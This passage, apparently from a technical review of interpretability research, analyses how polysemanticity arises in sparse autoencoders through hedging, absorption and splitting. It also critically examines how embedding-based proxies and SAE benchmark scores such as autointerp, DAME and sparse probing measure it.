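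In a second case, concepts 1 and 2 occur together on 5% of inputs and each occurs alone on 3%, while concept 3 occurs on another 5% and never with the others. Concepts 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, at about 0.59. But merging them gives a distortion of 0.06, while giving them separate atoms and omitting concept 3 gives a lower distortion of 0.05.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, two of which do not fit together well. The joint latent in the French contracts example has to stay off for a French letter. Without a bias, the encoder's response to a French contract is the sum of its responses to "in French" and "is a contract". If the sum is positive, at least one of the two responses must be positive, so the latent also fires for some inputs that contain only one of the concepts.

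A more natural latent would take the value 1 when both concepts are present and ½ when only one is. It would reconstruct a French letter as half of "in French" plus half of "is a contract", which gives a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½ instead of 1. This halves the distortion of every merged SAE above. Merging is then the better choice in all four examples, including the one where French contracts were rare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove a similar result in *Sparse but Wrong* for an SAE with no biases and two latents, only one of which is active at a time. They show that if two concepts at right angles ever occur together, the atoms with the lowest error are not the two separate concepts.

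Most real SAEs have a decoder bias, which can contain part of a concept that has no latent. If the concept has probability $p$, the best amount to include is $p$, which reduces the error caused by the missing latent from $p$ to $p(1-p)$. The table compares the four examples under the three sets of assumptions. Each cell gives the distortion with separate atoms, then with concepts 1 and 2 merged.

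| Example | Correlation of concepts 1 and 2 | All or nothing, no bias | Graded, no bias | Graded, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common French contracts | 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Rare French contracts | −0.07 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.20 |
| Independent concepts | 0 | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Rare but correlated pair | 0.59 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.048 / 0.03 |

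In the last column, merging is better than not merging for the two positively correlated pairs, equally good for the independent pair and worse for the negatively correlated pair. So once the SAE has a bias and graded latents, correlation predicts these results and joint occurrence does not.

Experiments with trained SAEs agree with the last column. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) trained SAEs with a single latent and a decoder bias on data with two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent's atom matched the first concept and the bias took up the second. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the atom also gained a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the second concept's component was negative.

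A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent is active exactly when concept A is present, and concept B has no latent. The best bias contains B in proportion to its probability when A is absent, $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$. The atom then supplies only the difference, $P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$, which has the same sign as the correlation between A and B. Without a bias, the atom supplies all of $P(B \mid A)$, which is positive if A and B ever occur together.

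Negative components are a form of polysemanticity that the toy model excludes, because its atoms can only add concepts. Negative components may be common in language models, since most pairs of topics rarely appear in the same text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent whose atom contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, a strong sparsity penalty removed hedging when the positive correlation was mild, because a blended latent also fires for the second concept alone, which increases the penalty. The penalty did not help when the second concept never occurred alone or when the correlation was negative, because blending does not make the latent fire more often in those cases.

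### Absorption and splitting

Hedging reduces the reconstruction error, whereas absorption leaves the error unchanged and reduces the number or size of active latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes absorption with the concepts "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". The second never occurs without the first, so an SAE with a separate latent for each needs two active latents for the word "short". It needs only one if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short" and turns the general latent off for that word. The general latent then seems to detect words that start with S, but it misses "short", which nobody would guess from its usual behaviour.

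The saving is easy to calculate. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, and let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the average sum of the two latents' values is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} .$$

This sum falls as $\delta$ rises, so a penalty on the latents' values always favours more absorption. In one of their artificial datasets, the general concept was present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so full absorption reduces the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The SAE they trained on these data showed absorption even though it had as many latents as concepts. It recovered all the concepts perfectly when they were independent.

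Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a public SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active for most tokens that start with S but not for "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. The specific latent's atom contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general one's, but the specific latent was about five times as active, so the two contributed similar amounts of that direction. Switching off the specific latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from its atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed direction.

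The exact measure detects only half of this problem. With full absorption, the atom for "short" is an equal blend of two concepts and scores 0.5. The general latent's atom still scores 0, because it points exactly along "starts with S" and $P$ does not depend on when a latent fires.

Feature splitting is often less harmful. The term usually means that a concept with one latent in a narrow SAE has several more specific latents in a wider one. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Both are easy to interpret, and whether one general latent or several specific ones are better depends on what a researcher wants to study.

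Mencattini and colleagues use "splitting" for something closer to absorption, in which one atom represents the sum of two concepts and another represents one of those concepts when it occurs alone. They argue that this can happen in narrow SAEs as well as wide ones. It can happen in the toy model if only one latent may be active. If we reduce recipes from 30% to 5% of inputs in the first example, an SAE with atoms for "French contract" and "in French" has a distortion of 0.15, against 0.2 for the earlier merged SAE and 0.35 for the best monosemantic one. But when two latents may be active, a split SAE never has lower distortion than the best monosemantic one, because separate atoms for "in French" and "is a contract" can reconstruct everything the split pair can. This kind of splitting therefore comes from the limit on the rate.

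### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with enough latents for every concept can still blend concepts if it activates too many or too few latents at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other, with an average of 11 concepts present per input and random correlations between them. They trained SAEs that activated an average of 5, 11 or 18 latents. The SAE that activated 11 recovered the concepts exactly. The one that activated 18 blended concepts in some latents but still got many right, while the one that activated 5 blended concepts in every latent.

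The blends gave the SAE a lower error than the true concepts would have, so they were not a failure of training. With 5 active latents, the SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built with the true concepts as its atoms and the same limit had an error of 4.88. The researchers also prove that, in this situation, small changes to the correct atoms can reduce the error, so training will move away from the correct answer even if it starts there.

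Training with too few active latents can also cause errors that remain after the number is corrected. In another experiment, the number of active latents changed gradually during training until it reached the correct value of 11. An SAE that started with 20 still found the right concepts, but one that started with 2 kept many incorrect atoms. This suggests that setting the number too low is worse than setting it too high.

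Correlation again determines the direction of the blending. In a smaller experiment with five concepts, an average of two were present per input, but the SAE could activate only 1.8 latents on average. Four of the latents acquired a component of the fifth concept, which was positive or negative depending on how that concept correlated with their own. There was no blending when the correlation was zero. The theorem for SAEs without biases predicts blending even then, and the difference is most likely due to the bias.

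Nobody knows how many latents an SAE should activate per token on a language model, but many SAEs probably activate too few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that small sets of latents detected labelled concepts best when about 200 latents were active per token. Many public SAEs activate fewer than 100.

### Is polysemanticity a data problem?

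Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is a problem with the data, but this is too strong, even for the toy model. They argue that reducing it without raising the rate or distortion requires changing the training distribution, not just the architecture or optimiser. The French contracts example partly supports this, because reducing the share of French contracts from 30% to 5% made separate atoms better with no change to the SAE.

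Adding a latent also solves the problem there. With three latents, a monosemantic SAE can represent all three concepts with no error and $P = 0$. This raises the rate from 0.6 to 1.1, so it does not contradict the claim as worded, but many researchers would happily accept the higher rate. A decoder bias can help without increasing the rate or the distortion. In the example with independent concepts, the best SAE with graded latents and no bias can merge the first two, with a distortion of 0.16 and a rate of 1.46. With a bias, an SAE that has separate atoms for the second and third concepts has the same distortion and a rate of 1.3.

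More width does not always help, because it also makes room for extra blends. In the French contracts example, a fourth latent could have a "French contract" atom alongside the three separate ones. The distortion would still be 0, but the rate would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, and $P$ would rise from 0 to 0.125. Any training method that rewards a lower rate therefore favours the polysemantic SAE. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue from geometry that splitting can reduce polysemanticity but is "not a universal solution", especially when one concept is a special case of another.

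Real SAEs show both hedging and absorption. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old atom contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as the width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. Absorption, by contrast, was more common in wider SAEs. Researchers cannot match an SAE's width to the number of concepts because they do not know that number. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) assume that SAEs for language models are always too narrow.

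Changing the training objective can also help. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct each activation from only its first few latents, then from a larger group, and so on. This discourages absorption, because a general latent in the first group cannot rely on a more specific one outside it. But each small group behaves like a narrow SAE and is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much the small groups count in the loss so that the two distortions of the general latent roughly cancelled. On artificial data with one general concept and three special cases, this gave almost perfect latents without any change to the data. When the three cases had different probabilities, the adjustment could not exactly balance all of them, so the right setting still depended on the co-occurrence law.

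Changing the data has a similar difficulty. Researchers could train an SAE on text in which French contracts are rarer, without retraining the language model. But they would have to know that "in French" and "is a contract" are the concepts to separate, and the underlying concepts are unknown. In their closing remarks, Mencattini and colleagues make a more moderate claim that fits the evidence better, calling for work on architectures, optimisation and data together.

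## What do proxies built on a unit's strongest inputs measure?

Researchers can look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly even without a list of the network's concepts. If these inputs fall into unrelated groups, such as cat faces and car fronts, the unit is probably polysemantic. One family of proxies automates this inspection. A second model turns each of the unit's strongest inputs into a vector called an embedding. Inputs that the second model treats as similar get embeddings that point in similar directions. A formula then measures how strongly the embeddings cluster into separate groups.

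These proxies therefore measure how varied a unit's strongest inputs are according to another model. Variety often goes with polysemanticity, but a unit can have one without the other.

### Splitting the inputs into two groups

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use the simplest version, which they apply to image models. They take a few dozen of a neuron's strongest images, crop each to the part that matters for the neuron, and embed the crops, by default with the image model DINOv2. A standard clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into two groups, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The score compares the sums of the two groups:

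$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Bigl(\sum_{v \in V_1} v,\ \sum_{v \in V_2} v\Bigr).$$

It is 0 if the two sums point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose every embedding has length 1 and the average cosine is $w$ within each group and $b$ between the groups. For large groups, the score is then about $1 - b/w$. The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a unit with a single concept, but in that case $b$ should be close to $w$ and the score close to 0. Because the cosine does not depend on the length of each sum, the formula gives a group of two unusual images as much weight as a group of eighteen.

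### Counting the labels

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, use words instead of distances. They represent each unit of an image model by 15 patches and ask GPT-4o to describe each patch with three labels, which may name objects, colours, textures, shapes and so on. GPT-4o should prefer labels that fit at least five of the patches. A smaller language model then merges labels with the same meaning. If label $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all the labels and there are $n$ distinct ones, the concept polysemanticity entropy (CPE) is

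$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i}{\log n} .$$

The numerator is the entropy, which is large when there are many labels and none dominates. Dividing by $\log n$ gives a score between 0 and 1.

This version fails for the clearest units. If all 15 patches get the labels "shark", "water" and "blue", each label has a share of one third and the score is 1, the maximum. Yu and colleagues therefore add dummy labels, each counted once, until there are at least 15 distinct labels. The shark unit then has three real labels with a share of 15/57 each and twelve dummy labels with a share of 1/57 each, and its score falls to 0.70.

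The table compares it with two other invented units. The first responds to eight patches labelled "cat", "fur" and "whiskers", and seven labelled "car", "metal" and "shiny". The second responds only to dogs, but their surroundings vary so much that "dog" is the only label that occurs more than once.

| Unit | Distinct labels | Score without dummy labels | Score with dummy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
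| Sharks in blue water | 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Cats and cars | 6 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Dogs in varied surroundings | 31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With the dummy labels, the shark unit scores below the cats-and-cars unit, as it should. But the dog unit, which has one concept, scores the same as the cats-and-cars unit, which has two. CPE therefore depends on everything that varies between the patches, including their backgrounds.

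### Requiring three kinds of evidence

The Polysemanticity Index, which Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, introduced, combines three scores. They embed a unit's 50 strongest patches with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then try dividing the patches into two, three, four or five clusters and keep the division with the best silhouette. For a patch whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The three scores are:

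- $S$, the average silhouette, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart;
- $Q$, the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the class labels of the images, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly;
- $D$, which measures how much better the best text description fits each cluster than the second-best one, averaged over clusters.

They compare each score with its distribution on scrambled data, which they call the null. If the null has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a score $X$ becomes $\hat X = 1/(1+e^{-(X-\mu)/\sigma})$, which is 0.5 for a score at chance level. The index is the product

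$$\text{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D .$$

Because the index multiplies its component scores, one low score is enough to pull it down. Units score high when they respond to a few distinct groups of inputs that are easy to name. A unit that responds to a jumble of unnameable textures scores low, although many people would call it more polysemantic than one that responds to cats and cars.

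Gupta and Kumar probably did not produce the null for $S$ the way they describe, by rotating all of a unit's embeddings together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the silhouette should also stay the same, apart from random variation in the clustering, and $\hat S$ should be about 0.5 for every unit. Yet they report that $\hat S$ perfectly separates real units in the last stage of the network from the null.

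### From images to text

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) adapts the recipe to language models. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a unit's activations, rather than only the few strongest. It embeds the excerpts, divides them into five clusters, and asks the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe what the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster have in common. PRISM then embeds the five descriptions with the same embedding model it used for the excerpts, giving vectors $s_1, \dots, s_5$, and the score is their average similarity:

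$$\frac{1}{10} \sum_{i<j} \cos(s_i, s_j) .$$

A low value means that the descriptions differ and the unit is probably polysemantic.

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measure monosemanticity without a second model. They describe each image by the set of SAE latents it activates. To score a latent, they take pairs of images that activate it and divide the number of latents the two images share by the number that either one activates. The average over pairs is the latent's coherence, and a high value should mean that the latent is monosemantic. For instance, a latent for bird wings tends to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers.

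This score partly depends on how many latents are active per image. Two images that activate a latent always share at least that one. If they share no others, their overlap is 1/19 (about 0.05) with ten active latents per image and 1/127 (less than 0.01) with 64. Filus and Pokuciński found higher coherence in TopK SAEs with 10 active latents than in those with 32 or 64, and some of that difference comes from this minimum overlap. Coherence also cannot distinguish a concept from others that usually occur with it. When an SAE merges two concepts because they occur together, the merged latent will tend to fire in consistent surroundings and look coherent.

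Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) introduced the Visual Polysemanticity Score in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for image classifiers that make their decisions through a layer of concepts. The score uses vision models to measure how much the image regions behind each learned concept vary. They report it alongside CPE, whose labels come from a language model, because they wanted a finer-grained measure.

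### Do people agree with the scores?

Dreyer and colleagues ran the most careful user study. They recruited more than 218 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for separate studies of several scores. In the polysemanticity study, each participant completed 28 tasks. In each task, they looked at a neuron's 20 strongest image patches and said whether the patches had one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers scored one theme as 0, two or more as 1, and none as 0.5. Each task also included a control question with patches from either one clear neuron or a mixture of two. The researchers discarded results with less than 72% of the control questions right, which left 85 of the 108 results.

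The computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. The two-cluster score also did better than the average similarity of all the patches, which suggests that looking for groups adds useful information. However, participants saw only the strongest patches, so the study shows that the score captures how many themes people see in those patches, but not whether the neuron also responds to something else. The researchers also used their own similarity measure to choose the clear neurons for the control questions, so filtering participants on those questions may have favoured people who saw images the way the embedding model does.

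To test CPE, Yu and colleagues showed people 300 pairs of units and asked which unit's patches had more concepts in common, with three people judging each pair. CPE agreed with them on 75% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers gave people and GPT-4o the same list of things to look for, including colour, texture and brightness. The agreement therefore suggests that GPT-4o counts visible attributes much as people do, but it does not establish that CPE measures polysemanticity.

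The human check of PRISM was much smaller. One of its co-authors described the clusters for six units without seeing the model's descriptions, then rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. The ratings correlated well with the scores, but six units and one rater are too few to rely on, and the rater had helped to develop the method.

Similar descriptions are evidence of a single concept only if they fit the unit, and PRISM's other results cast doubt on whether they do. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions of a neuron were often hardly more similar than five picked at random. This could mean that the neurons are extremely polysemantic or that the descriptions are poor. The second looks more likely, because when the descriptions were tested on how accurately they distinguished texts that Gemini wrote to fit them from unrelated texts, the average score was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The SAE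 latents tested on Gemma 2 came out as the most monosemantic units, yet their average description scored 0.43.

Gupta and Kumar tested their index by editing images instead of asking people. For ten high-scoring neurons, they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most with another patch from the same cluster, and the activation rose by 0.15 on average. Using a patch from one of the neuron's other clusters lowered the activation. This suggests that the clusters differ in a way that affects the neuron's activation, but the drop is slightly puzzling because patches from every cluster were among the neuron's strongest inputs.

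### Where the scores disagree

These scores rank the stages of the same network differently, which suggests that they don't measure the same property. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, Gupta and Kumar's index is clearly higher in the last stage than in the stage before, while CPE is lowest in the last stage and highest in the middle ones.

The formulas probably explain these results. Units in the last stage tend to respond to whole objects or large parts of them, which have names and match class labels, so $\hat Q$ and $\hat D$ are high. Units in the stage before respond more to textures and patterns, which lower those two scores, but GPT-4o can give them many different labels. Neither result shows which stage is more polysemantic.

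The scores also differ on whether bigger networks are more polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues found higher polysemanticity in the small network ResNet-18, which they attribute to superposition, since it has fewer neurons in the layer they studied. Yu and colleagues found that CPE rises with the number of layers. These results conflict less directly, because Yu and colleagues averaged over four stages while Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the layer before the output. But when Yu and colleagues changed only how they chose patches, selecting them by how strongly they activated the unit rather than by how relevant the unit was to the network's decision, CPE fell as networks got deeper.

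### What else changes the scores

The first influence is how the second model measures similarity. Some embedding models give fairly similar vectors to all inputs. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average cosine between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for another image-and-text model, BLIP2, and only 0.07 for DINOv3. An earlier monosemanticity score, based on the similarity of a latent's inputs, was highest with CLIP embeddings and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE was trained on.

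The approximation $1 - b/w$ shows how large the effect could be on the two-cluster score. A unit that responds to two unrelated kinds of image would score 0.86 with $b = 0.07$ between the groups and, say, $w = 0.5$ within them, but 0.35 with $b = 0.52$ and $w = 0.8$. Scores from different embedding models are therefore not comparable. Even for two versions of CLIP's text model, the correlation between $D$ scores for 200 neurons was only about 0.21.

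An embedding model may also group inputs differently from the network under study. Dreyer and colleagues mention the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish, which are similar in meaning but may function quite differently in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

The number of clusters also matters. Suppose a language-model neuron has exactly two concepts, and PRISM's descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 if they concern the same concept and 0.3 otherwise. If three of the five clusters cover the first concept and two cover the second, four of the ten pairs match and the average similarity is 0.54. If the split is four to one, six pairs match and the average is 0.66, so the neuron looks more monosemantic although its concepts are the same. With only two clusters, by contrast, a neuron with three concepts must have at least two of them in the same cluster.

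How often each concept appears in the data has a similar effect. If a neuron responds equally strongly to two concepts, one of which is 100 times as common as the other, its 20 strongest inputs have an 82% chance of containing no example of the rarer concept. The neuron then looks monosemantic, though it could look polysemantic on a different dataset. Yu and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s on ImageNet pictures, one trained as part of CLIP and the other on ImageNet. The CLIP model had a higher CPE, and they suggest that the mismatch between its training data and the test pictures partly explains this.

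Looking only at the strongest inputs can hide polysemanticity even when both concepts are common. In the earlier example with two neurons, the second neuron's activation is 0.8 for an English contract, 1.2 for a French letter and 2.0 for a French contract. Given enough French contracts, all of its strongest inputs will be French contracts. These form one coherent group, so every score in this section would tend to make the neuron look monosemantic. The proxies are therefore least reliable for concepts that often occur together, which are also the concepts SAEs are most likely to merge.

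Sampling weaker inputs would help, but it also adds noise. When PRISM used excerpts from the lowest quarter of a neuron's activations in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.69 on the same accuracy measure, about as well as descriptions of random sentences. Excerpts from the top 1% gave 0.85. The number of inputs also affects the Polysemanticity Index. Rankings based on 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only 0.42 with those based on 50.

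### Same word, different meanings

Proxies can also overstate polysemanticity. A neuron in a language model may detect the word "bank", which is a single property of the text, and so fire in sentences about unrelated topics such as loans and rivers. A sentence-embedding model would tend to put the loan sentences and the river sentences in separate clusters, so PRISM would probably count this neuron as polysemantic.

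In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap in neurons' responses comes from shared words. They used sentences in which people had marked each word's meaning, and selected 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings. They then compared pairs of sentences that shared one of these words and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning (through a synonym), or neither. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the model's neuron activations at the word in question.

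In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing only the word produced more overlap than sharing only the meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To express the size of the effect, they divide this gap by the difference between sharing both and sharing neither:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}} .$$

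If the effects of word and meaning add up, the word accounts for a share $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$ of their total. In Llama 2 70B, $R_{\text{lex}}$ was 0.45, so the word's share was just under three quarters. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%. These shares are approximate because the effects may not add exactly. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from addition was below 0.04 in every model, but in Llama 2 70B that could be nearly as large as the gap of 0.041.

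The comparison also favours words over meanings in most of these models. Seven of the nine process text from left to right, so they process "bank" without any later words that would show which kind is meant. The other two process the whole sentence at once, and in those the word's advantage shrank more steeply across the layers. Some of the word's advantage may therefore arise because the context needed to tell the meanings apart had not yet appeared.

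SAEs do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both meanings, and quadrupling the width of a GPT-2 SAE made almost no difference. Some of these latents may not detect particular words, since a latent that fires on a large share of inputs can fail to distinguish meanings without doing so. The study's main example responded about equally to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs.

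Shared words affect counts of polysemantic neurons less than these figures suggest. Among neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word, but this applies only to inputs containing words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa lowered the scores of GPT-2 neurons that respond consistently to a particular word, the number of flagged neurons fell by 6.5% in one middle layer and by 10.4% on average across layers. The correction covered only the 50 neurons that best detect each word, so the true reduction may be larger. It also needs text already labeled with the meaning of each word, so researchers cannot yet apply it to ordinary data.

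## What do proxies built on explanations, labels and interventions measure?

Most comparisons of SAEs score latents by how useful they are rather than by how varied their strongest inputs are. They test whether a description predicts when the latent fires, whether the latent detects a concept that people have labelled, and whether changing the latent affects only that concept. A latent that represents several concepts should do worse on all three tests. But a polysemantic latent can still pass because each test covers only some of its firings, and a monosemantic latent can fail for other reasons.

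SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, contains eight scores, which they group under four qualities: concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and disentanglement. They do not present any of the eight as a measure of polysemanticity alone. The reconstruction score, loss recovered, compares the language model's error in predicting the next token when it uses its normal activations ($H_{\text{orig}}$), the SAE's reconstructions ($H^*$), or zeros ($H_0$):

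$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}} .$$

If the three errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95. Polysemanticity doesn't consistently raise or lower this score, since merging two concepts can improve a reconstruction. The score is relevant here because some of the other scores correlate closely with it.

### Describing a latent and predicting its firings

In the SAEBench version of autointerp, the language model GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate a latent, with the activating words marked, and writes a description. In a separate call, the model receives only the description and 14 unmarked passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Two of the passages are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two are sampled from the other passages that activate it, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. The score is the share of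 correct predictions, measured on a sample of 1,000 latents. If none of the random passages activates the latent, answering "no" every time scores 71%.

Polysemanticity should lower the score because a description of one concept doesn't predict firings on another. The size of the drop depends on how many of the firings come from the other concept. Suppose a latent responds to French text, but 5% of its firings come from recipes in other languages, and the description mentions only French. On a balanced test, where half the passages activate the latent, predictions based on the description are right for every silent passage and for 95% of the firing ones, so the score is 97.5%. In general, if a share $q$ of the firings comes from concepts missing from the description, the score is $1 - q/2$. Even a latent whose firings are split equally between two concepts would score 75% with a description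 of only one.

The SAEBench test is more lenient because only 4 of the 14 passages activate the latent. If those four were a random sample of its firings, the expected score would be 98.6%, and there would be an 81% chance that none was a recipe and the latent scored 100%. If recipes activate the latent only weakly, they are even less likely to be among the four. Other errors also lower scores by much more than this expected loss of 1.4 points. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average autointerp score of 0.84 for a widely used SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

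Some of those errors come from vague descriptions, and some from concepts that are hard to put into words. A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues noted that "stop" can score well as a description of a latent that fires only on "don't stop" or "can't stop", because few of the other passages contain the word.

A description can also list both concepts, and "French text or recipes" would score 100% for the latent above. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) concludes that autointerp measures whether a latent's concepts can be put into words, not how many there are. This is true of the test as it stands, though anyone who read the description would notice that it lists unrelated concepts.

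A score that doesn't use a language-model judge still has the same problem if researchers calibrate it against autointerp. For *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about one subject. For each pair, their score takes the largest difference in any latent's average activity between the two stories, adds the largest departure of any latent from its usual activity, and subtracts a penalty for having many active latents. They set the penalty to match SAEBench's autointerp scores, which they call "ground truth", and reached a rank correlation of 0.71 on 48 SAEs. This makes the score a substitute for autointerp that takes less compute, but the agreement is not independent evidence that either score measures polysemanticity. A single latent can also determine the result for a pair, whatever else it responds to.

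### Ranking passages instead of detecting firings

Zhang and Wang propose a stricter test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), as part of their Atomic Interpretable Unit framework. They derive five requirements from the purpose of latents, which is to serve as the basic units in explanations of a model's behaviour. Each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have one latent, no concept should be missing, no latent should be unused, and few latents should be active at a time. DAME tests the first requirement.

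A latent's dominance is its average share of the total activity. If $z_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ on input $x$, its share on that input is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|} .$$

DAME sorts an SAE's latents by dominance, divides them into quarters and samples 20 from each. This is meant to keep the many minor latents from obscuring problems in the few that matter most. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of all activity.

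A language model, told to use at most 15 words, then describes each latent from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. Given only that description, the model must rank three other passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's activation range. The score is the share of rankings that are fully correct, so random guessing scores about 17%.

This lets a rare second concept lower the score more. Suppose again that 5% of a latent's firings are recipes, now spread evenly over its range, and that the description mentions only French. If all three passages in a question activate the latent, at least one will be a recipe 14% of the time. The latent could lose up to 14 points, compared with 2.5 on the balanced detection test. But the loss still depends on how common the second concept is, and the description can still mention both concepts. The word limit does little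 to discourage this, since descriptions averaged 23 words in one set of 28 SAEs.

Zhang and Wang compared DAME with other scoring rules on 80 artificial features. For each feature, they wrote a correct description and one that reversed which passages had high and middle activity. DAME gave the correct description the higher score all 80 times. A method that predicts the level of activity did so 67 times, and methods that only predict whether a feature fires did so at most 22 times. This shows that ranking captures differences in strength that the other tests largely miss, but none of the features had a hidden second concept.

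Zhang and Wang's main finding is that the most dominant quarter of latents scored lower than the rest. Across more than 600 SAEs, the dominant latents averaged 61.8% and the others 64.1%, and the dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired about equally often, and when they used a stronger language model on six of the SAEs. In two SAEs selected because they showed the gap, it was 11.8 and 9.5 points under DAME, but almost zero for the same latents under a test like ordinary autointerp. Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity.

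The evidence for polysemanticity is weaker than that name suggests. The average gap of 2.3 points is small, and in SAEs for the larger Qwen3 models, dominant latents scored lower in only 42% to 50% of cases. A latent with one concept can also get a low ranking score if its strength is hard to predict from a short description. If dominant latents did badly because 15 words were too few to list their concepts, longer descriptions should have helped them most. When Zhang and Wang raised the limit to 60 words, scores rose slightly overall but the gap did not shrink. The model might still have missed weaker concepts, since it was given only each latent's 20 strongest passages. Zhang and Wang say that the test does not determine how many concepts a latent has.

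### Finding a labelled concept in a few latents

Other scores start from a concept that people have labelled. For $k$-sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a speech is in French. They average each latent's activity over a text and select the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They then train a linear classifier on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. Their main results use $k = 1$.

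A latent for French that also responded to contracts would score lower if some of the non-French texts were contracts. If the test contained only parliamentary speeches, no contracts would appear and the latent could score 100%. The classifier also sets its own threshold, so, as Chanin notes, the score does not penalise a latent for firing too often. If the latent fired weakly on recipes and strongly on French text, the classifier could set its threshold between the two, and the recipes would not lower the score.

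Monosemantic latents can score badly too. Suppose an SAE has no general French latent but has one for French news and one for French fiction, and each fires on half of the French texts. On a test with equal numbers of French and other texts, each latent has an accuracy of 75% at detecting French. A latent that fires on all of the French texts and half of the others has the same accuracy.

SAEBench measures splitting and absorption with a narrower set of labels, the first letters of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe for each letter on the language model's activations and treat the probe's direction $p$ as the true concept direction. They then find the latent that best detects the letter. If adding another latent improves detection by more than a small threshold, they count that latent as part of a split and include it among the letter's main latents.

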